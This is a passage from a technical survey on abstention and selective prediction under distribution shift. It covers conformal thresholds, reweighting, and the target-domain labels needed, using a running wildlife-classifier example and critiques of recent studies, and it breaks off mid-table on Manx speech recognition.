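These results assume a training procedure that always finds the best-fitting rule in the class, which can take far too long even for simple classes. In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) replaced this procedure with one for learning when noise affects only one of the two labels. They also proved that learning with such one-sided noise and selective prediction on arbitrary test inputs are fundamentally equally hard. Researchers believe that learning with one-sided noise is slow even for halfspaces, which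 are rules with a single flat boundary.

In *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024), Goel, Shetty and colleagues gained speed by making assumptions about the source inputs, for example that they follow a Gaussian distribution. The target inputs can still come from anywhere. Their algorithm looks for a polynomial whose squared values are much larger on average over the target inputs than over the source. It rejects the inputs where those values are largest and repeats until no such polynomial remains. It then makes predictions with a polynomial fitted to the source labels.

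For halfspaces with perfect labels, the running time grows as the number of input features raised to a power of order log(1/ε). When no halfspace fits the labels perfectly, the power is of order 1/ε⁴, ignoring smaller factors. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁴ is 10,000, so the algorithm is far from practical even though it is called efficient.

Goel and colleagues also show how the guarantee weakens when no rule fits perfectly. Let λ be the smallest total of source error and target error that any one rule in the class achieves, and let η be the permitted share of source rejections. The bound on target errors is a constant times λ/η, plus ε. In the example where the label changes back, suppose 10% of target inputs lie above 50. Every threshold that fits the source is wrong on those inputs, so λ may be as high as 0.1. With η = 5%, λ/η is 2, and the bound is useless. Estimating λ would require target labels,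 which the learner doesn't have.

Other algorithms accept or reject the target data as a whole. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (2025) extends this approach to regression and to simple classes of neural networks, again with assumptions only about the source inputs. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, without such assumptions, rejecting the whole target and rejecting individual inputs are equivalent problems, so rejecting the whole target does not avoid the computational difficulty.

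Work on rejecting individual inputs has continued. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) first trains a classifier on source labels, then uses unlabelled inputs from both distributions to decide where to trust it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) adapts Rejectron to sequences of actions, where a system imitates an expert and can hand control back. For cases where no rule is perfect, *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a stronger definition of success than usual. Researchers have therefore not settled what error rate an algorithm should have to achieve.

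### Few errors, but perhaps no answers

All the guarantees for perfect labels assume that the same rule labels both source and target data. Goldwasser and colleagues give illegal images as an example where this is plausible, because the law defines them by their content, but they note that the law could change. In the ecologists' case, the assumption would fail for wolf–dog hybrids, which the two reserves label differently, and the ecologists couldn't detect this from unlabelled photographs.

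The guarantees can also weaken when even the best single rule in the assumed class makes a few errors. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if this rule is wrong on up to 2% of inputs in each distribution, no algorithm can always keep both target errors and source rejections below 5%. If it is wrong on up to 32%, that threshold rises to 20%.

Flexible classes need a lot of data. With a VC dimension of 1,000, Rejectron's bound on target errors drops below 100% only at about 440,000 source examples. Engineers can still use neural networks in algorithms like this, but the theorem then guarantees little about the results.

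Even when every assumption holds, a system can meet the joint bound without answering any target input. If no photograph from the second reserve could have come from the first, a system could accept every photograph from the first reserve and reject every one from the second. With no target errors and no source rejections, its result would be perfect under the theorem, but the ecologists would get no labels for their new photographs.

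The bound is also weak when the system answers few target inputs, because it limits errors as a share of all target inputs, not just those answered. Suppose the classifier is right on 5% of photographs from the second reserve, and the theorem limits errors to 2.2% of all photographs from that reserve. The system must then reject at least 92.8% of them. If it answered every photograph the classifier gets right and made as many errors as the bound permits, its selective accuracy would be 69%. If it instead rejected every photograph the classifier gets right, all its answers would be wrong, and the bound could still hold.

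## Does a threshold set on familiar data hold on unfamiliar data?

A threshold set on familiar data sometimes holds on unfamiliar data, but the usual guarantees do not cover this case. The ecologists could label some photographs from the first reserve, find a threshold at which the classifier makes few enough mistakes, and keep that threshold in the second reserve. Unlike the methods in the previous section, this requires no assumption about which rule produces the true labels, but it does assume that the new photographs resemble the ones used to set the threshold.

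### Setting a threshold with an upper bound on error

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure that works with any confidence score. The engineer sets aside a calibration set, which consists of labelled examples that the model did not train on, and then takes four steps:

1. List *K* candidate thresholds before seeing which calibration answers are right.
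2. For each threshold, count the accepted answers and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper confidence bound on the error rate among accepted answers, allowing each bound a chance of at most δ/*K* of being too low.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound is within the permitted error rate, choose the one that accepts the most answers. If there are none, report that the target is out of reach.

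The usual choice in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the error rate at which the chance of seeing so few errors is δ/*K*. Because the *K* chances of failure add up to at most δ, all the bounds hold with probability at least 1 − δ, and the engineer can safely pick among them. The algorithm in the paper does not divide δ by *K* and tries every calibration score as a threshold, so the paper's proof does not cover it.

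*ShiftGuard* applies the same idea to a CIFAR-10 classifier that is 93% accurate, with 315 candidate rules and a permitted error rate of 5%. One threshold accepted 846 of 1,000 calibration images, and the classifier mislabeled 15 of those, an error rate of 1.8%. The upper bound on the error rate was 4.0%, so the threshold passed. Hoeffding's inequality, a simpler alternative, would have given a bound of 9.0%. Of 10,000 test images, the system answered 84.8% and got 2.05% of those wrong.

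With 250 calibration images, the same score reached only 71% coverage. Even a threshold that let through no errors had to accept at least 171 of the 250 images to pass. *ShiftGuard* includes no shifted data, so these results show how the procedure performs when its assumption is reasonable.

That assumption is exchangeability. Calibration and target examples are exchangeable if every ordering of them is equally likely. This holds for independent draws from a single distribution, but not when the calibration photographs come from a clear reserve and the target photographs come from a misty one.

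### Turning sets of labels into abstentions

Conformal prediction uses a calibration set to decide which labels to list for each input. Suppose the ecologists want the list to contain the right species 90% of the time. They take 99 calibration photographs of foxes and look up the probability the classifier gave to "fox" in each. If the 90th highest of these is 0.30, they list "fox" for any new photograph with a fox probability of at least 0.30. They find a cut-off for every other species the same way.

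If the cut-off for "badger" is 0.25, a photograph with probabilities of 0.60 for "fox" and 0.32 for "badger" gets both labels. The system answers when a photograph gets exactly one label and abstains when it gets several or none.

If the new fox photographs are exchangeable with the calibration ones, at least 90% of their lists will include "fox". This guarantees set validity, which is different from selective accuracy. Suppose the lists omit the right label for 10% of inputs and the system answers 20%. The system could answer every input that has a faulty list, and half its answers would then be wrong. A valid conformal predictor can therefore be unreliable when it answers only a small share of inputs.

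### The same ranking with a different error rate

A certified threshold can fail on new data even if the confidence score ranks answers as well as before. In the earlier worked example, one threshold gave 95% selective accuracy when the model was right on 80% of inputs, but only 20% when it was right on 5%. The AUROC for errors was the same in both cases. If the classifier's accuracy differed this much between the two reserves, more calibration photographs from the first would only give a more precise estimate of the 5% error rate among accepted answers there. A smaller loss of accuracy does less harm. The same threshold gives 90% selective accuracy when the classifier is right on 66% of photographs, and 83% when it is right on half.

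Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found a similar failure in systems that detect cars from laser scans. They chose thresholds to limit the average share of wrong detections among those accepted in each scan. That share exceeded the limit for some thresholds that were set on near objects and applied to distant ones, or set in clear weather and applied in rain. The AUROC did not fall in rain, so someone who monitored only the AUROC would have missed the problem.

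Those results treat every scan as independent, but successive scans from one drive are very similar. When Patel and Jung counted each recorded drive once, neither dataset was large enough to show whether any limit held. The thresholds that passed also rejected most correct detections. A scan with no accepted detections counts as having no errors, so a threshold that accepts almost nothing can meet the limit.

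Question difficulty matters in the same way for language models. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold set on easy questions to keep a Qwen model's error rate below 10% led to a 23.3% error rate on hard ones. A threshold set on hard questions was safe, but so strict that the system also declined to answer almost all the easy ones.

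### An audit of network intrusion detectors

*The dashboard says “perfect”* (Ahmed, Rahaman and colleagues, 2026) tests conformal abstention on a shift that combines several kinds of change. It uses two public datasets of network traffic, recorded in 2017 and 2018 on university-scale test networks. Each example is a flow, which summarizes the traffic between two machines in 77 measurements. The detector labels each flow as benign or as one of six types of attack.

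They trained each detector on three quarters of one year's data, calibrated it on the remaining quarter and tested it on the other year. They did this in both directions, usually with three random seeds. No labels from the test year influenced the training, the adaptation or the choice of model.

Benign traffic made up 44.9% of the 2017 data and 28.5% of the 2018 data. The attacks had changed too. For example, different software generated some of the floods of traffic used to overwhelm a server. Many botnet flows from 2018 had measurements that would have indicated benign traffic in 2017, so the relation between input and label had also changed.

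When tested on data from the year they were trained on, the models had F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.99, averaged equally over the seven classes. F1 combines the share of a class that a model detects with the share of those detections that are correct. On data from the other year, the average scores fell to 0.21 to 0.44. The main model, based on decision trees, classified about half of the other year's flows correctly, whichever year it was trained on, mostly because it recognized benign traffic.

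The table shows results for conformal sets designed to contain the right label 90% of the time. The second model in each direction used ranks and ratios instead of the raw measurements, in the hope that these would change less from year to year.

| Training and test years | Model | Set validity | Abstention rate | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, then 2018 | Trees | 15.3% | 84.4% | 97.9% |
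| 2017, then 2018 | Trees, ranks and ratios | 1.6% | 96.0% | 41.4% |
| 2018, then 2017 | Trees | 26.3% | 53.8% | 42.3% |
| 2018, then 2017 | Trees, ranks and ratios | 6.6% | 59.0% | 37.4% |

The model was right on only 49% of flows when it answered everything, so the 97.9% in the first row looks like a success for abstention. Ahmed and colleagues call this a usable way to sort traffic for human analysts. But they do not report which classes the accepted flows belonged to, and the 97.9% is hard to judge without that information.

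The closest evidence comes from a related neural network whose most confident predictions were collected for further training. At least 92% of the collected flows were benign in every run, and five of the seven classes were missing. In a typical run, the collection seems to have contained 35,297 benign flows and 769 from one type of attack.

If the accepted flows in the first row had a similar mix, the system was mainly recognizing ordinary traffic. This could save analysts some work but would do little to detect attacks. If the system labelled every accepted flow as benign, about one in fifty of them would have been an attack.

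Correctly answered flows made up 15.3% of the total (15.6% × 0.979), which accounts for all of the set validity. The sets for the declined flows, 84.4% of the total, must therefore have been empty or wrong in nearly every case and would have been almost no help to an analyst.

In the other direction, abstention reduced accuracy. The results for each class imply that the tree-based model would have been right on about 50% of the 2017 flows without abstaining, compared with 42.3% of those it accepted. The model recognized no flows from one type of attack, which made up 22.5% of the 2017 traffic. Confident mistakes on those flows could explain the drop, but the paper gives no breakdown to confirm this.

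These results come from a single pair of datasets, and traffic on a test network may differ from traffic on a real one. Some of the printed figures also conflict. The table of flow counts doesn't match the class shares given above, although the shares are consistent with the accuracy of a model that called every flow benign. In the last row of the results, answering 41% of flows with 37.4% accuracy should give a set validity of at least 15%, unless the answers sometimes differed from the single label in the set.

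### Estimating and repairing accuracy without labels

Ahmed and colleagues also tested ways to estimate accuracy from unlabelled data. One method, average thresholded confidence, picks a confidence level so that the share of calibration inputs above it matches the model's accuracy on those inputs. If the model is right on 95% of them, 95% have confidence above that level. The method then assumes that the model's accuracy on new inputs equals the share of them above the same level.

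One neural network labelled almost every flow as benign, with confidence above 99%. It detected no attacks, but the method estimated its accuracy at 100% in all six trials. Its true accuracy was 28.5% on the 2018 data and 44.9% on the 2017 data, which matches the share of benign traffic in each year's data. The method also estimated the ordinary tree-based model's accuracy at 96.3%, when it was 48.8%.

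Agreement between models was little better. Two models that call everything benign agree perfectly, whether or not they are right. Ahmed and colleagues used each method to choose among the candidate models in 12 trials. Using thresholded confidence, they never selected the best model and six times selected one that detected no attacks. Using agreement, they selected the best model twice and one that detected no attacks three times.

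Attempts to adapt the models without labels also had mixed results. Pseudo-labelling treats a model's confident predictions on new data as true labels and trains on them. The engineers tried two filters to exclude bad labels. The first accepted a flow only if its conformal set contained exactly one label. The second also required a neural network and a tree-based model to make the same prediction, and kept only the most confident predictions for each class.

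Neither filter could restore the missing attacks, because the confident predictions contained no examples of most of them. Pseudo-labelling lowered the model's average F1 score in all four comparisons. With the stricter filter, it fell from 0.41 to 0.27 on the 2018 data and from 0.31 to 0.25 on the 2017 data.

Another method rescaled each measurement so that its distribution matched the training year. This raised the tree-based model's F1 score from 0.32 to 0.42 on the 2018 data but lowered it from 0.37 to 0.23 on the 2017 data. A third method, meant to correct for changed class proportions, estimated that 75% of the 2018 traffic was benign when the true share was 28.5%. This method assumes that each type of traffic looks the same as in the training year, which was not true here.

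Ahmed and colleagues conclude that none of their methods beat the unadapted model in both directions. This is true compared with the tree-based model. Two adapted neural networks did beat the unadapted neural network in both directions, but their gains on the 2017 data were small enough to be due to chance.

### The abstention rate as an alarm

The abstention rate was a better warning sign. On data from the training year, the system abstained on roughly 10% of flows. On data from the other year, the tree-based model abstained on between 42% and 85%, depending on the direction and seed. An operator could have seen this change immediately, without labels. In the worked example, the abstention rate also rises from 46% to 84% when accuracy falls from 80% to 5%.

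However, every trial involved a severe shift, so an alarm that was always on would have had the same perfect record. The audit doesn't show how often harmless changes would trigger the alarm. The abstention rate is also a poor guide to the accuracy of the answers that the system still gives. The tree-based model abstained much more often on the 2018 data than on the 2017 data, but its accepted answers on the 2018 data were much more accurate.

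An overconfident model can also keep the alarm from going off, although Ahmed and colleagues argue that it can't. Suppose every class has a cut-off of 0.99, and the model gives "benign" a probability of 0.999 for every flow. Every set would then contain exactly one label, "benign", and the system would never abstain. The reported abstention results are for tree-based models and don't include the neural network that detected no attacks.

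*BOKBO* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this kind from a test with simulated robots. Each robot considers several versions of an action and selects the one with the best score. A small network predicts whether that action will be unsafe, usually because the robot would press too hard on an object. The robot abstains if the predicted risk is above a threshold set on calibration data.

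Singh and colleagues created the different versions by adding random noise to a planned action. When they increased the noise beyond the calibrated range, the median share of executed actions that were unsafe rose from 2.7% to 8.7%, above the 5% limit. The robot also abstained less often, on 16% of decisions instead of 22%, so an alarm triggered by a rise in abstentions would not have detected the failure.

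### Shifts that the threshold survived

The same robots handled three other shifts better: more random behaviour from the underlying model, unfamiliar objects, and a different set of tasks. As one would hope, they acted less often, with coverage falling from 78% to about 70%, and the median share of unsafe actions stayed between 3.8% and 4.4%.

In a harder test, Singh and colleagues left three of the ten tasks out of the safety predictor's training. The median shares of unsafe actions on those tasks were 5.2%, 5.7% and 9.4%. They count the limit as met on two of the tasks, although all three medians were above it.

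The robot results are also weaker evidence than the claimed guarantee suggests. The theorem is supposed to limit the share of executed actions that are unsafe, but the calibration rule limits unsafe actions as a share of all decisions, including abstentions. At 78% coverage, a 5% limit on the share of all decisions allows up to 6.4% of executed actions to be unsafe. At 10% coverage, it would allow 50%. Only 8.6% of the robots' decisions were unsafe before abstention, so these successes are weak evidence about models that are usually wrong.

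In *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, Sharma and Dutta (2026) studied three image classifiers that match images with written class names. They calibrated conformal sets on ordinary ImageNet photographs with a target of 90%, then used the same cut-offs on other images. The table shows set validity for the scoring method that held up best.

| Test images | CLIP | OpenCLIP | SigLIP |
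|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs, collected similarly | 88.8% | 87.1% | 87.7% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 90.1% | 87.5% | 90.5% |
| Sketches | 86.1% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| Photographs chosen to fool classifiers | 81.7% | 64.9% | 73.9% |

The guarantee held almost exactly for two of the models on renditions. More surprisingly, CLIP came close to the target on sketches even though its top answer was wrong on about 52% of them. It did so by listing more labels, an average of 27 per sketch compared with 12 per familiar photograph.

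Sharma and Dutta then had the models abstain whenever a list contained more than five labels. On sketches, CLIP kept 47% of the images, and its lists for these averaged 2.3 labels and included the right one 88% of the time. This is a substantial improvement for a model that is usually wrong, but a list of two or three labels still doesn't identify which one is right.

Set validity also varied widely between classes. On sketches, 10% to 12% of classes had a set validity below 70%, and the worst had zero. A class's accuracy or confidence on familiar photographs barely predicted whether it would fall below 70%. When Sharma and Dutta used the models' own predictions on the sketches to set a cut-off for each class, overall set validity fell to between 61% and 71%.

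As with the language models, calibrating on harder data was safer. Cut-offs calibrated on sketches gave a set validity of about 93% on ordinary photographs, while those calibrated on photographs gave 86% on sketches. The ecologists could use this approach only if they knew the first reserve was harder than the second.

Thresholds have also transferred between similar writing tasks. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds for language models on LongFact, a collection of long factual answers, and used them on another, FactScore. Error rates stayed broadly in line with the targets, particularly the stricter ones. These rates are averages over several models, so the thresholds may not have worked for every model.

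### Reweighting the familiar data

If the inputs have changed but the relation between input and label has not, the ecologists may be able to correct the calibration set. They give each calibration photograph a weight equal to the density ratio

*w*(*x*) = *p*_target(*x*)/*p*_source(*x*)

so that photographs of a kind that is more common in the second reserve count for more. Suppose misty photographs make up 10% of the first reserve and 50% of the second. A misty calibration photograph then gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and a clear one gets 0.5/0.9 = 0.56.

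Suppose also that a threshold accepts the same fraction of misty photographs as of clear ones, with an error rate of 20% on the accepted misty ones and 2% on the accepted clear ones. The error rate on the calibration set is 3.8% without weighting and 11% with it, and the ecologists should expect the weighted rate in the second reserve. They can use the weighted rate to choose a stricter threshold without labels from that reserve.

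Conformal prediction can use the same weights when it sets its cut-offs. According to *KMM-CP* (Laghuvarapu, Deb and Sun, 2026), the relation between input and label must be the same in the source and the target, the ratio of target to source input densities must be known, and every kind of input in the target must also occur in the source. The prediction sets then contain the correct label for target data at least as often as intended, on average.

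The price is a smaller effective sample. If a few photographs carry most of the weight, the result depends mainly on them. A common measure is the effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)²/(sum of the squared weights)

With 1,000 calibration photographs and the weights above, the effective sample size is 360. If misty photographs make up only 1% of the first reserve but 90% of the second, each misty photograph has a weight of 90, and the effective sample size falls to about 12. If no calibration photograph is misty, reweighting cannot show how the classifier performs in mist.

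Better weighting methods cannot entirely remove the uncertainty that weighting adds. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that the uncertainty unavoidably includes a term based on the chi-squared divergence, which equals the variance of the weights on source data. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) similarly concludes that, for error rates, large weights can require larger calibration sets, while capping the weights reduces the variability but generally biases the estimate.

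In practice, the ecologists would have to estimate the density ratio. A common approach is to train a second classifier to tell which reserve a photograph came from. If it is trained on equal numbers of photographs from each reserve and gives a photograph a 99% probability of coming from the second, that photograph gets a weight of 0.99/0.01 = 99. At 99.9%, the weight is 999. An error of 0.9 percentage points can therefore change the weight about tenfold, and such extreme probabilities are most likely when the distributions of photographs from the two reserves barely overlap.

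Laghuvarapu and colleagues use kernel mean matching, which weights the calibration set so that its average features resemble the target's, without estimating the ratio directly. The method also caps each weight. Even if the match is perfect, their bound on the error in set validity shrinks only with the square root of the effective sample size. By their formula, guaranteeing an error of at most five percentage points with 95% confidence takes an effective sample of about 15,500, although actual errors may be much smaller.

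They also offer a selective version for source and target data that barely overlap. It simultaneously chooses weights for the calibration data and drops target inputs that have no close counterpart there. They report that, on benchmarks for predicting molecular properties, their approach more than halved the gap between actual and intended set validity compared with existing methods.

The selective version stabilizes the estimate by declining unfamiliar inputs, so its results apply only to the inputs it keeps. If the second reserve were misty all year and the first never were, the ecologists would have almost no inputs left to answer. Even with good overlap, reweighting would not have fixed the intrusion detectors. Where 2018 attacks had the same measurements as benign 2017 traffic, giving the old flows more weight would only have repeated the benign label.

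## Why is training data from the new domain needed as well as abstention?

Abstaining doesn't correct wrong answers, so the system can give no more right answers than the predictor gives at full coverage. A better confidence score brings the system closer to that limit, but only a better predictor raises it. If most answers are wrong because the training data contained nothing like the target data, the most direct way to improve the predictor is to train it on labelled examples from the target domain. Unlabelled examples are easier to get, but they improved the intrusion detectors only slightly.

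Suppose the ecologists have 1,000 photographs from the second reserve and a choice of two classifiers. One classifies 8% of the photographs correctly and the other 60%.

| | 8% accurate | 60% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers available | 80 | 600 |
| TPR/FPR needed for 95% selective accuracy | 219 | 13 |
| Coverage at 95% with a perfect score | 8.4% | 63% |
| Coverage at 95% with an AUROC of 0.85 | 0.03% | 19% |

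The last row uses the bell-curve score from the earlier worked example. The score separates right answers from wrong ones equally well in both columns, but the second classifier can answer hundreds of times as many photographs. A better predictor therefore gives more right answers and makes them much easier to pick out.

### Solar panels in Madagascar

In *When Bigger is Worse*, Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi (2026) describe a model with almost no predictions worth selecting. They used five sizes of YOLO11, a family of networks that draw boxes around objects, to look for rooftop solar panels in drone photographs of Madagascar. All five had trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs.

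The networks' score, mAP50, runs from 0 to 1. A box counts as right if it overlaps a real panel closely enough, and the score averages the share of right boxes as the confidence threshold falls and the detector finds more panels. Without further training, no network scored above 0.004. Any reliable subset of detections could only be very small, because the score covers every threshold. A detector that found only 1% of the panels, at a threshold where 95% of its boxes were right, would have scored nearly 0.01.

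COCO's 80 types of object don't include solar panels, so solar panels are like a species missing from the ecologists' list. Mbobda-Kuate and Kasmi conclude that training on COCO gave the networks nothing useful for this task, but the near-zero scores don't show that. A network with no label for solar panels may still have learned to recognise edges and shapes that help it learn about panels later. Testing this would require comparing these networks with the same ones trained from random starting weights, and the paper reports no such comparison.

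Further training on local images (fine-tuning) made a large difference. The table shows the smallest network's scores on cities that were not in its training data.

| Share of training images | Low resolution | High resolution |
|---|---|---|
| None | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 10% | 0.389 | 0.421 |
| 100% | 0.422 | 0.459 |

The paper gives the size of the full training set as both 7,180 and 8,977 images, so a tenth of it is about 720 to 900 images. Those images produced most of the improvement. Training on the full set added only 0.03 at low resolution, about as much as using sharper images did. A score of 0.459 still means many missed panels and false alarms, so a confidence threshold remains useful, and there are now enough correct boxes for it to select.

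### Three uses for target labels

The ecologists could use labelled photographs from the second reserve to train the classifier, so that it gets more answers right. They could also use them to train an error predictor, which improves the order in which the system accepts answers, or to check a threshold by measuring how often the accepted answers are wrong.

The ecologists can't safely use the same photographs to fine-tune the classifier, train the error predictor and check the threshold. Suppose they fine-tune the classifier on 1,000 labelled photographs, and it then gets 990 of them right but only 60% of new ones. An error predictor trained on those 1,000 photographs would have only ten mistakes to learn from, whereas 1,000 new photographs would provide about 400. Checking the threshold on the training photographs would be even more misleading, because it would suggest an error rate of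 about 1% if the system answered everything, when the true rate was 40%.

An error predictor also tends to do better on the examples it learned from than on new ones, so it needs separate examples for setting the threshold. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) divides the labelled data at random, using one part to train a model that predicts where the old classifier is right and the other to set the thresholds. Terven and colleagues trained their selector on answers to 2,000 questions and used another 500 questions to turn its scores into probabilities. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reserves 5% of each dataset for calibration and tests on another 25%.

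When labeled examples are scarce, engineers can train the classifier on four fifths of them and record its predictions on the remaining fifth. They repeat this with a different fifth held out each time, until every example has a prediction from a classifier that didn't train on it. The error predictor can then learn from all the examples, but engineers still need fresh labeled examples to check the final threshold.

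Checking one overall threshold can take fairly few labelled examples, since 59 accepted answers with no errors are enough to support a claim of 95% accuracy. Checking every class separately takes far more. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, Han, Qu and colleagues (2026) study conformal sets that must contain the right label equally often for every class. They prove that unlabelled target inputs can't determine efficient cut-offs when the shift is unrestricted.

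Their alternative is to label some target examples of each class. With *K* classes, a permitted miss rate of α and a permitted chance of failure of δ, each class needs at least

ln(δ/(2*K*)) / ln(1 − α)

examples, rounded up. For 182 species, α = 10% and δ = 5%, that is 85 photographs per species, or 15,470 in all. With fewer examples of a species, the method lists that species for every photograph, which is safe but useless. If one species appears in only one photograph in a thousand, the ecologists would have to look through about 85,000 random photographs to find 85 of it.

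Sometimes labels from the new domain are needed only to set the threshold. *You Only Pass Once* (2026) reports tests of probes trained to give a third output, "cannot answer", when a question lacked the necessary information. In a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, a probe trained on one dataset caught only 8% of such questions in another. A probe trained on a third dataset declined 91% of the answerable questions in the first dataset and 70% in the second.

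In a larger model, however, the first probe's score still ranked the questions in the second dataset well (AUROC 0.93), so a new threshold might have been enough. But the failures and the good ranking come from models of different sizes, and detecting missing information is a different task from detecting wrong answers.

### Training an error predictor on unfamiliar questions

An error predictor may benefit from unfamiliar data even if it comes from a different domain than the target. Kamath and colleagues tested this in 2020 with BERT, a small language model by current standards. They trained BERT on SQuAD, a set of questions whose answers appear in short Wikipedia passages, and used five other sets of questions as unfamiliar data.

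In each experiment, the engineer received 2,000 labelled questions from one of the five datasets. Another dataset was hidden until the final test, which mixed 4,000 of its questions with 4,000 from SQuAD. Kamath and colleagues averaged the results over all 20 ways to choose the two datasets. Their error predictor was a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Its only inputs were the length of the passage, the length of the answer and the five highest softmax probabilities.

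| Use of the 2,000 unfamiliar questions | Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| None | Error predictor trained on SQuAD | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Training the question-answering model | Softmax probability | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Training the error predictor | Error predictor trained on both | 56.1% | 29.4% |
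| None | Perfect score | 74.9% | 66.6% |

Kamath and colleagues found that labels from a different unfamiliar domain from the test questions were more useful for training the error predictor than for training the question-answering model. When the labels came from the same dataset as the test questions, training the question-answering model worked better. It gave an area under the risk–coverage curve of 16.4, compared with 17.9 for training the error predictor (lower is better).

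Results on SearchQA, a set of trivia questions with snippets from web searches, show why target labels helped the model so much. The original model answered 18.0% of these questions correctly, and training on 2,000 of them raised its accuracy to 59.8%. To reach 95% selective accuracy with the original model, the system would have had to accept right answers at 87 times the rate of wrong ones. After the extra training, the required ratio fell to 13. Training an error predictor on those 2,000 questions instead would have left the model able to answer at most 18.0% of the questions correctly. On the other four datasets, training on 2,000 questions from each raised accuracy by between 2 and 12 percentage points.

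The error predictor's advantage also depended on mixing familiar and unfamiliar questions. When every test question was unfamiliar, it did about as well as softmax probability. In the mixed test, it could do better by learning to trust answers to SQuAD questions more than the rest. Passage length, which differs greatly between the datasets, was one of its most useful measurements, and removing it lowered coverage at 80% accuracy from 56.1% to 51.7%. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the predictor helps on mixed data than that it helps rank answers within an unfamiliar domain.

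Recent work with larger models supports the idea that an error predictor needs varied training data. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained only on TriviaQA did worse on NQ-Open than always abstaining. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) tested probes that detect when a model has misread text in an image. The best probe averaged an abstention accuracy of 0.636 on datasets it hadn't trained on, but checking whether repeated answers agreed did better. A probe trained on the most varied dataset reached 0.675, slightly ahead of the agreement check.

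*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes transferred reasonably well between datasets in the same field, especially in mathematics, but not consistently between fields, such as from factual questions to mathematics. This is consistent with the success of Davidov and colleagues, whose probe transferred from one set of mathematical problems to another. An engineer who can't get labels from the target domain should therefore look for labels from several related domains.

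### Choosing which inputs to label

If the ecologists can afford only a few hundred labels, they may do better by choosing the photographs than by taking a random sample. Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2023), in *ASPEST*, developed an early method for choosing labels with abstention in mind. It starts with a classifier trained on source data and a set of unlabelled target inputs. It briefly trains five copies of the classifier in slightly different ways, then works in rounds, ten by default:

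1. Average the probabilities from the five copies, including earlier versions saved during training.
2. Ask people to label the inputs for which the two most likely classes are closest in probability.
3. Train the five copies on these labels and the source data.
4. Train them further on some of the inputs for which the average confidence is at least 0.9, using the averaged probabilities as targets.

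The last step uses probabilities instead of treating the top class as certain, so that the copies don't become overconfident in a wrong label.

The largest improvement came on a classifier trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers. Its accuracy was 99.4% on handwriting but 24.7% on house numbers. With a perfect confidence score, it could have answered 27.4% of the photographs at 90% selective accuracy. With softmax probability as the score, it answered 0.08%, or about 20 of more than 26,000.

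After people labelled 1,000 of the house numbers for training, the classifier was 89.2% accurate, and the system could answer 94.9% of the photographs while meeting the 90% accuracy target. People had to handle only about 5% of the photographs, including the 1,000 they had labelled. Most of this improvement came from the classifier becoming more accurate, since abstention had to raise accuracy by less than one percentage point to meet the target.

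On harder tasks, target labels left more for abstention to do. The table gives the highest coverage at 80% accuracy with 500 labels.

| Shift | One network, random labels | Five networks, random labels | ASPEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs to clip art | 25.6% | 30.8% | 37.4% |
| Product reviews by new users | 13.7% | 34.4% | 38.4% |
| Tables of product data | 63.6% | 70.7% | 77.9% |

ASPEST beat five networks given labels for randomly chosen examples by 4 to 7 percentage points, but some of this gain came from its extra training on confident predictions rather than from its choice of examples to label. On the house numbers, Chen and colleagues also added a technique that adapts the classifier to unlabelled images. It slightly improved the area under the accuracy–coverage curve with 500 labels, but such techniques reduced the area by more than four percentage points with 100.

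Choosing the most uncertain inputs for labelling misses confident mistakes. Nobody would be asked to label the dhole that the classifier confidently calls a fox, because it is not near the boundary between two species. Chen and colleagues observed that methods of this kind made classifiers more accurate but left them overconfident, while methods that chose varied inputs avoided the overconfidence but produced less accurate classifiers. With 1,000 labelled house numbers, a method that chose uncertain inputs reached 82% accuracy, and one that chose varied inputs reached 60%. ASPEST still chooses uncertain inputs and uses averaging to limit overconfidence.

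The ecologists also can't use labels chosen this way to check a threshold, because the most uncertain inputs have a different error rate from the ones the system will accept. In the experiments, Chen and colleagues used the correct labels for all the test data to find the best threshold for each target. A user would need a separate random sample to find one. The ecologists should therefore spend part of their budget on difficult photographs for training and part on random ones to check the threshold.

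Later research has broadened the question of which examples to label. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) looks for labels that will help when subgroup proportions change. For example, a classifier may have learned to identify birds by their usual backgrounds and then be given many images of birds in other surroundings.

### What counts as data from the new domain?

Data from the right country, language or type of animal may still be too unlike the target. In *How I Built ASR for Endangered Languages with a Spoken Dictionary*, Bartley and Ragni (2025) trained a speech recogniser for Cornish, which has about 600 speakers. They fine-tuned Whisper, a general speech model, on 39 hours of one person reading aloud.

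Word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. It was 7.7% on read speech similar to the training recordings and 72.6% on an interview with another speaker. The interview was only five minutes long, so the second figure is imprecise, but the difference is far too large for that to explain. Although both recordings were in Cornish, the training data suited only the read speech.

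Bartley and Ragni varied the training data more systematically for Manx, which has about 2,200 speakers. The table shows word error rates on three kinds of speech.

| Training speech | Amount | Careful speech | Reading aloud | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
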